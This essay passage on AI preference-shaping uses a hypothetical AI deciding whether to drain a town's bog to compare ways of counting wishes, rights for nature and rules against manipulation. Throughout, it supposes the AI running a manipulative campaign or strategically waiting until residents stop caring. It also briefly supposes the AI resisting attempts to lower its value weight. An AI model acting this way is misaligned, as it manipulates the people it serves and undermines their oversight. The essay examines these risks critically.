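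This extends an idea from population ethics. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The corresponding view about wishes is that we should satisfy the wishes people have, but a new satisfied wish adds nothing to the total.

The campaign then has no point, because the 800 people's new love of the digital model does not count. Draining the bog yields 5,000 units a year, while keeping it yields 8,000. A compromise would count new wishes at a fraction *f* of their full strength. The campaign would then yield 5,000 + 8,000*f* units a year, which exceeds 8,000 once *f* is more than 0.375. A designer who is only mildly suspicious of new wishes would therefore still let the campaign go ahead.

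The waiting plan doesn't involve giving anyone a new wish in order to satisfy it. If only the attachments of people alive at the time count, the AI finds 496 supporters in year 35 and drains the bog. If it counts all the wishes that will exist whatever it does, it has to include those of the newcomers, who will be born anyway and will mostly prefer farmland. The original residents' attachments could outweigh the newcomers' wishes only if they still counted after the residents died, so this view helps only if combined with the previous one.

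It is also awkward for people who love wild places. Americans came to love the forest after generations of fearing it, and on this view their new love added nothing in itself. Other benefits aside, there would also be no reason to teach a child to enjoy mosses, or to keep the bog for people who might learn to love it. Defenders can say that a child already has the capacity to enjoy mosses, so a walk to the bog reveals an attachment more than it creates one. But a clever enough AI might then say the same about an attachment to the digital model.

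### Wishes that people have adjusted

Perhaps how a person came to have a wish matters more than when. The social theorist Jon Elster's model of an adaptive preference was the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why we should judge a policy's justice by how well it satisfies people's wants if the policy's own limits have already shaped those wants. He distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberate efforts to want less, such as those the Stoics recommended.

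The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the idea prominent in work on poverty. She described badly nourished women in a dry part of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that they could expect better. Their earlier lack of complaint didn't mean they were well off. Nussbaum therefore judges how people are doing by a list of things they should be able to do and be, which includes living with concern for animals, plants and the natural world.

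Serene Khader, another philosopher who writes about development, is more careful about which adjustments should worry us. Roughly, she worries about preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones.

These accounts fit some cases of environmental loss. A resident who loved the bog and, after it is drained, says it was only a swamp is behaving like the fox. But a child who grows up with five pairs of swallows has no wish for fifty because she never had a reason to form one, not because she gave it up. Her indifference to the missing birds doesn't prevent her from flourishing the way hunger and dirty water do, so it would probably pass Khader's test.

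A more basic difficulty is that discounting a preference only takes weight away. In year 35, protecting the bog requires more people to want it, and disqualifying someone's indifference doesn't turn it into a wish. The AI could do better if it disqualified the wish for farmland, but that wish doesn't come from the newcomers having adjusted to farmland, since the bog is still there.

Discounting prevents the campaign if the AI looks ahead. It foresees that love of the digital model won't count, so it expects 5,000 units a year and leaves people alone. But if someone else has already run the campaign, the town's love of the model counts for nothing and nobody wants the bog, so the AI drains the bog for the farms.

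Some philosophers deny that adaptation is a defect at all. Dale Dorsey argues that a preference's being adaptive is not in itself a reason to discount it. Someone who loses the use of her legs may come to care less about climbing and more about music, and it would be insulting to tell her that her love of music doesn't count. Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be good for a person as she now is, even if it looks bad from her earlier standpoint. The inhabitants of Barry's plastic world could say the same of their preference for electronic birds.

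Love of the bog may be adaptive too. Perhaps the 800 grew up in a wet valley without much else in it and learned to love what was there. If adjusting to one's surroundings disqualifies a wish, it disqualifies many of the wishes that protect wild places. A defender of the bog might reply that people who learn to love a bog have discovered something worth loving, which people who learn to do without one have missed. That may be true, but it judges the two wishes by the worth of their objects, which a preference-serving AI can't do.

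### What informed people would want

The AI could try to correct faulty wishes instead of excluding them. It would then follow a person's idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and reasoned well. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In the changing-preference model, this means picking one set of preferences and judging everything by it.

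In year 60, the AI then asks how many people would want the bog if they knew what was there, what used to be there, and that no one could put it back, instead of how many want it now. About 378 residents already want it. If 122 of the other 622, or roughly one in five, would also want it if they knew this, the AI keeps the bog.

There are good reasons to think that counting some of these wishes would help. The British survey of garden birds suggested that people often see no need to protect a species because they don't know it is declining. The Costa Rican taxpayers were willing to pay to protect deep-sea seeps after watching two minutes of film. Counting better-informed wishes helps most when the AI uses up the bog a fifth at a time, because a generation that knew the bog's original size would refuse the second cut.

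But a correct baseline need not produce any attachment. Readers who learn that Britain once had rhinoceroses usually find the fact interesting but are not otherwise affected by it. A newcomer could know the bog's whole history, reason without error and still prefer farmland. Information can lower support as well as raise it. Some of the 800 may love the bog because they think nobody has touched it since the last ice age. If the parish records show that monks dug peat there and the holes filled with water, a few of them might lose interest. Nobody has measured the net effect of better information, so the figure of one in five could be too high or too low.

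The answer also depends on what counts as well informed. Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Richard Brandt's description of an ideal observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". A resident may want to save the bog after vividly imagining it at dawn, but want to drain it after vividly imagining a young family getting its first farm. She can imagine both, but someone has to decide how long she dwells on each and which comes last. Growing up beside the bog or on the farm would teach her things about that place that no book could, and would probably make her love it.

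A designer might require the ideal observer to be able to appreciate nature properly. This would protect the bog in almost any town, but only because the designer has already defined proper appreciation to include wanting bogs to exist. If the designer requires only facts and sound reasoning, the standard remains one of preference satisfaction, and people who meet it may let the bog go. Krieger's critics faced the same choice when he proposed to educate people out of wanting real trees, because his programme and a nature walk could both pass as information.

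Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach an ideal state of mind, so the AI would have to predict what people would want if they did. The residents couldn't check the prediction against their own wishes, because the AI could always say that they were not yet well enough informed. An AI that gained from draining the bog could therefore easily settle on a prediction that favoured draining it.

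Even perfect idealisation would have drawbacks. Its great attraction is that it counts everything a person cares about. The woman who never goes near the bog would rather we saved it than bought her a holiday, and if we buy her the holiday because that is what is good *for her*, we put our idea of her life above her own. But the AI has to count everyone else's concerns in the same way. Suppose 2,000 people in a distant city, calm and perfectly informed, each want the bog covered in concrete as strongly as the 800 want to keep it. On an idealised preference view, the AI should order the concrete, even though these people will never visit and would gain nothing from it except that it is there.

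We could exclude these people because their wish is pointless or destructive, but then we are again judging wishes by what they are for. We would also have to decide who has wishes that count. If wanting something doesn't require consciousness, a developer could outvote the town by running enough programs that want concrete. Counting the wishes of everyone who might ever exist doesn't help, because for each possible person who would love the bog there is another who would hate it.

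Counting better-informed wishes still helps, because many people who would let a wild place go are mistaken about what they are losing. But it offers no protection when a newcomer understands what the bog is and still does not want it.

The table shows how each way of counting deals with the two plans if the AI starts while 800 people want the bog.

| Wishes that count | Stops the campaign? | Stops waiting? | Main cost or gap |
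|---|---|---|---|
| Those people have at the end | No | No, and the AI can drain the bog at once | Ignores everything people wanted on the way |
| Those people had at the start | Yes | Yes | Fixes a shifted baseline and ignores newcomers on every subject |
| Those people would have had without the AI | Yes | No | Ignores good influence and allows other people's campaigns |
| Current ones, with influence forbidden | Yes | No, unless draining itself changes wishes | Leaves the AI little to do |
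| Current ones, over the next month only | Yes | No | May give up the bog for a quick gain |
| Every set that could arise, compared with inaction | Yes | Yes, if the bog would otherwise survive | Protects gravel as firmly as the bog |
| Those of the living and the dead | Only if the AI can discount corrupted wishes | Yes, if a dead supporter counts for a quarter | Keeps old prejudices in force |
| Existing attachments, with nothing for new ones | Yes | No, unless the dead count | Gives no value to learning to love something |
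| Those that are not adaptive | Yes, if the AI looks ahead | No | May exclude love of the bog too |
| Those people would have if well informed | Perhaps | Perhaps | Depends on who defines "well informed" |

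## What could protect a thing that no one minds losing?

Every way of counting wishes has gaps or serious drawbacks, so a town that wanted something better could look for protection beyond the AI's tally of wishes. It could give the bog legal rights, limit how an AI may influence people, or try to keep its residents interested in wild places. It could also insist on an AI that gives some weight to the bog itself.

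### Rights for rivers and forests

Tribe thought American law made people who felt a duty to nature base their case on their own enjoyment of it. In *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, he suggested letting them sue on behalf of a forest or a river without showing that anyone had lost the use of it. He drew on a proposal by the legal scholar Christopher Stone to appoint guardians for such things. Courts already recognised the rights of churches, partnerships and corporations, and Tribe thought accepting a new kind of rights holder was largely a matter of getting used to it.

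These rights could give way to stronger claims, as human rights do when they conflict. Tribe rejected the idea of counting what trees and animals want, although Sagoff read the proposal that way. A guardian of the bog would argue that the town needs a good enough reason to destroy it, not that the moss prefers to stay wet. A slightly higher total of satisfaction might not be a good enough reason.

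New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Two people act for the river, one nominated by Māori tribes with interests in it and the other by the government. Parliament also transferred the Crown's share of the riverbed to the river, set up a fund of NZ$30 million for its health, and required officials to consider its status in decisions that affect it. But the law did not change private land ownership or existing water permits, including those for a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the headwaters. The law settled a very old claim by Māori who regard the river as an ancestor, so people already cared a great deal about the river before it became a legal person.

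Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature, and anyone may ask the authorities to enforce them. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that mining exploration in Los Cedros, a cloud forest with many rare species, violated those rights, and cancelled the permits. The constitution tells the state to restrict activities that could lead to the extinction of species, and the court did not require proof that a mine would cause an extinction.

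A right of this kind reduces the number of people who have to care. The bog needs 500 supporters in the AI's sum, but under a law like Ecuador's it needs only one person willing to go to court and judges willing to listen. The waiting plan would then fail in year 35, when 496 people still want the bog, and probably in year 100, when about 280 do. An AI could still run a campaign, but the law would remove most of the gain because the AI couldn't drain the bog afterwards. It might have to campaign for repeal as well.

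Tribe worried that people would see nature's rights as a convenient fiction. Corporations have rights too, but nobody thinks that dissolving a corporation violates its right to life. A town that saw the bog's rights this way might drop them as soon as they became expensive. Tribe thought the fiction would still be useful, since it would make environmental damage easier to challenge in court.

He also expected that if people recognised the rights of animals they could easily sympathise with, their sympathy would spread to other animals, and perhaps eventually to plants, though he offered no evidence that it would reach as far as moss. He admitted that sympathy gets harder the less a creature resembles a human being. Hurting a dog upsets people more than hurting a frog, and he doubted that anyone would flinch at the extermination of a colony of protozoa.

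### Rules against manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to a person or group. The distortion does not have to be intended.

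The last condition makes the bog hard to protect. If an AI deceived the 800 people into loving the digital model and they ended up contented, it would be difficult to name a victim. A lawyer might argue that losing a lifelong commitment through deceit is a significant harm in itself, but the Act's preamble mentions damage to health and financial interests, which are different kinds of harm. If the only thing lost is an impersonal good, the ban may well not apply.

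OpenAI's own rules have no such condition. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to not allowing their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. The company revised the document in October 2026, and the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that commitments of this kind did not change. On a natural reading, they would rule out the campaign whether or not anyone came to harm. But they are a company's promises about its own products, and the company can rewrite them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully match the revised document.

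The revision is also relevant to the idea of acting on what people would want if they were better informed. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, a model may raise facts or consequences that a person has overlooked and help her to reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as her decision. An AI that followed this rule could tell residents that nobody can replace the bog's rarest moss. It could not drain the bog, or overrule residents to keep it, on the basis of a prediction that they would agree if they were well informed.

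The five values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In this summary, minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Those could include the loss of a bog, but none of the values as summarised mentions nature.

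Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, the constitution says, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also weigh the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, which would cover the rattlesnake but not the bog. However, the constitution also says Claude should respect what it inherits and cannot replace, including in the natural world. This comes close to a concern for impersonal goods, although it leaves open how much weight they should get and whether they matter for their own sake.

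Rules against manipulation don't stop an AI from waiting until no one minds losing the bog, and neither does the constraint on influence in the changing-preference model. The rules would cover waiting only if the AI deliberately kept quiet about the bog when people asked.

### Limits on how far an AI may move people

*Constructive Alignment* begins from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. Its proposal is to let an AI pursue people's well-being within five limits, one of which restricts how far it may move their preferences:

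$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$$

Here θₜ stands for people's preferences at time *t*, π is the AI's policy and π₀ is a comparison policy. The distance *d* measures how far apart people's expected preferences are under the two policies. This distance may not exceed δₘₐₓ at any time, and its sum over time may not exceed the budget *B*.

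For the town, let θ be the number of people who want the bog, and let the comparison policy be to do nothing. If the largest gap the rule allows is 50 people, the AI can't win over all 800 to the digital model. But in the waiting example, it could still persuade 50 of the 548 people who would otherwise want the bog in year 27. That leaves 498, so the AI can drain the bog eight years early. If it waits until that year to persuade them, it uses only 50 of its budget. The rule limits the size of the shift in what people want, so it can still allow a small shift that decides the outcome.

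In education, for example, the comparison policy might be what a human tutor would do rather than doing nothing. Suppose the designer compares the AI with a good teacher who takes every class to the bog, and that under her influence 700 people would want it in year 35. An AI that just waits leaves only 496, which is 204 fewer, so it breaks the rule. A limit on influence can therefore rule out waiting as well, but only if the designer has already decided that people ought to learn about the bog. *Constructive Alignment* leaves that choice and the sizes of the limits to designers.

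The other four limits help in some cases. One forbids the AI to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out false claims about drainage. It does not cover moral disagreement, so it does not affect newcomers who know the facts and prefer farmland. Under another, the AI should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This favours keeping the bog, but less strongly as the AI becomes more confident that interest will not revive.

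A third limit is on what people would regret, judged by the preferences they end up with. Residents who have come to love the digital model would regret nothing, so a campaign that won them over would satisfy this limit. The last limit is on conflict between a person's everyday wants and her deeper values. If a woman wants cheaper food but also wants wild places to survive, an AI could reduce the conflict by talking her out of either wish. *Constructive Alignment* favors adjusting the more practical goal, but its formula measures only how much the two conflict.

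None of the five gives weight to the bog itself, because the AI's aim is still human well-being. They are better suited to protecting the residents from an AI than to protecting things the residents may stop caring about.

### Keeping people interested

If newcomers cared more, waiting would not work. In the earlier calculation, 20% of them want the bog. If half did, it would survive for good. The town could try to raise that share with better records, more contact with nature and more ambitious plans, but researchers know little about how well any of these works.

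In the Harbin survey, people who were more interested in visiting nature tended to know more about their environment. Gao and colleagues asked 14 questions about the environment, past and present. They estimated that each step up a five-point scale of interest was associated with about 6% more correct answers overall, and about 11% more on the questions about the past. The estimate for direct contact with nature was similar, but chance could explain it. About a third of respondents said they paid little attention to nature during their visits.

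Gao and colleagues conclude that being in a place may not be enough without curiosity. They suggest signs, workshops and conservation projects that residents can join, but they did not test any of these. People who already like nature may simply learn more about it, and people can know how many fish there used to be without wanting them back.

Records might help with that knowledge. A quarter of respondents said they lacked sources for learning about the local environment. One of them, a young researcher, could find no database of what the area used to be like, and most of the web pages that once described it had disappeared. *Constructive Alignment* cites earlier work by the same researchers in which correcting students' mistaken theories changed their preferences about education. So facts can sometimes change what people want, although that study was not about wild places.

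Baselines can also shift in planning. Officials who expect little support for restoration may propose only modest measures, and people then come to expect no more. Gao and colleagues mention a remedy from the ecologist Adrian Manning and others, who in 2006 suggested setting a very ambitious goal and working backwards to the first steps. A town with a third of its bog left would decide what the valley should look like in sixty years, perhaps using old maps, and then work out which ditches to block first. This could stop an AI from using up the bog a fifth at a time, because the town would measure each cut against the goal. But people have to want a bog at least a little to choose such a goal, and Gao and colleagues report no measured effect.

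### Is teaching people to care also shaping?

A teacher who takes children to the bog so that they will come to love it is shaping their preferences. A farmer who shows them his calves may be doing the same. *Constructive Alignment* includes moral education and anti-smoking campaigns among its examples of shaping that institutions practise openly. People often justify anti-smoking campaigns by saying that addiction or misinformation had distorted what smokers wanted. A child bored by moss is neither addicted nor misinformed, so the teacher needs a different justification.

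She could point out that she tells the children the truth, doesn't hide what she hopes they will feel, and lets them go home unimpressed. An AI that left the bog out of its answers to teachers would at least fail on openness, because the plan depends on nobody noticing. This seems to me the most promising way to tell her teaching from the AI's omission, since it doesn't require anyone to settle whether the bog has value of its own. It applies equally to the farmer. Some children will prefer the calves, so honest teaching can't guarantee the bog enough supporters.

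Honesty may not be enough when an AI talks to everyone in town. Children who hear the teacher's enthusiasm also hear from the farmer and their parents, and can compare their views. An AI that answered most of the children's questions could drown out everyone else, even if all it taught them about moss or calves was true. This is a reason for elected officials to decide in public what the AI should teach, and for people to have other sources.

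### Giving the bog some weight of its own

A designer could add a term for the bog to the AI's sum. The AI would no longer be purely preference-serving, though preferences could still make up most of what it counts. Let *w* be the yearly weight of the bog's existence, whatever anyone thinks of it. With *n* supporters, and with the farmland worth 5,000 units, the AI keeps the bog as long as

$$10n + w \ge 5{,}000$$

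If *w* is 2,000, the bog needs only 300 supporters, and in the waiting example the AI drains it in year 89 instead of year 35. If *w* is 3,000, the AI never drains it, because the number of supporters never falls below 200. Even a weight of this size would not protect the bog if the valley were needed for a reservoir worth 20,000 units a year.

The campaign is harder to stop. The digital model and the farmland together produce 13,000 units a year, and the bog produces 8,000 plus *w*, so with a weight of 3,000 the AI is still 2,000 units a year better off if it campaigns. A rule against manipulation would stop the campaign but not the waiting, so the weight and the rule work best together.

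The designer doesn't have to be sure that impersonal goods exist. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the bog has value of its own, and that this value would be 10,000 units a year, the expected value is 3,000 units a year. But the 10,000 is a guess, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can measure the value of a bog and the satisfaction of a wish on a common scale. She would also have to decide what else to give weight. If every bog, moss and old song had some, the AI might leave people very little room to change anything.

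An AI with this concern could also have a reason to manipulate people into loving the bog, so that they wouldn't ask for it to be drained. The rule against manipulation therefore has to cover making people care more as well as making them care less. The AI might also resist attempts to lower the weight. In the revised Model Spec, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI likewise says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should exercise good judgment while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A weight that the town sets in public, and can change, fits that approach better than one the AI chooses for itself.

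### Can protection outlast the people who wanted it?

If the town can change the weight, however, it can also set it to zero. All these protections have the same problem, because once no one cares about the bog, a council can repeal its rights, leave the guardian's post empty or stop teaching children about it. But if the founders make a rule that nobody can repeal, later residents have to live by values they don't share. This is the strongest objection to protecting a thing by rules, and I don't think any reply fully answers it.

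A law can protect something no one minds losing, because someone still has to want the law changed enough to bring that about. Those who want the farmland may do so, but they would have to persuade neighbours who have no strong feelings either way. The difficulty also depends on the kind of law. New Zealand's parliament could end the Whanganui River's legal status by an ordinary majority, whereas Ecuador's rights of nature are in its constitution. In November 2025, a clear majority of Ecuadorian voters rejected calling an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have dropped those rights. Voters had many reasons unrelated to forests, so the rights may have survived partly because they were in the same document as other things people wanted to keep.

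An AI acting as the bog's guardian could solve the problem of enforcement. It could check the ditches every week and go to court when someone dug a new one, even if no human was interested. But the better it did this, the more the residents would be living under a rule none of them wanted.

Defenders of such rules can reply that every policy shapes the values of later people. A town that drains its bog for farmland influences what its children will want, and so does a town that lets the bog dry out without deciding anything. Tribe, in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, even hoped that setting wilderness aside would make the people who did it less inclined to treat nature as something to use. This reply defeats the complaint that protection interferes with preferences that would otherwise be untouched. But it doesn't show that today's residents may choose any future they like for their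 descendants, because a developer could use the same argument to justify replacing real trees with plastic ones.

Tribe warned that if people treated the existing order as sacred, those who are poor now might stay poor for good. He wanted commitments that people feel bound by but can revise, and thought the procedures for revising them should also be open to change. He admitted that this offered very little guidance on deciding actual cases.

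One such procedure would allow the bog to be drained only after two votes held twenty years apart, with a public account of what the bog contains and who would gain from draining it. A campaign whose effects wore off within months would win at most the first vote. The AI could run another campaign before the second, but people would have had twenty years to notice what the AI had done. The procedure would only delay the waiting plan. If the first vote took place in year 35, about 398 people would still want the bog at the second, and the bog would lose again. Draining it would also destroy any value it had of its own. To prevent that, the town would have to give the decision to someone it could not overrule.
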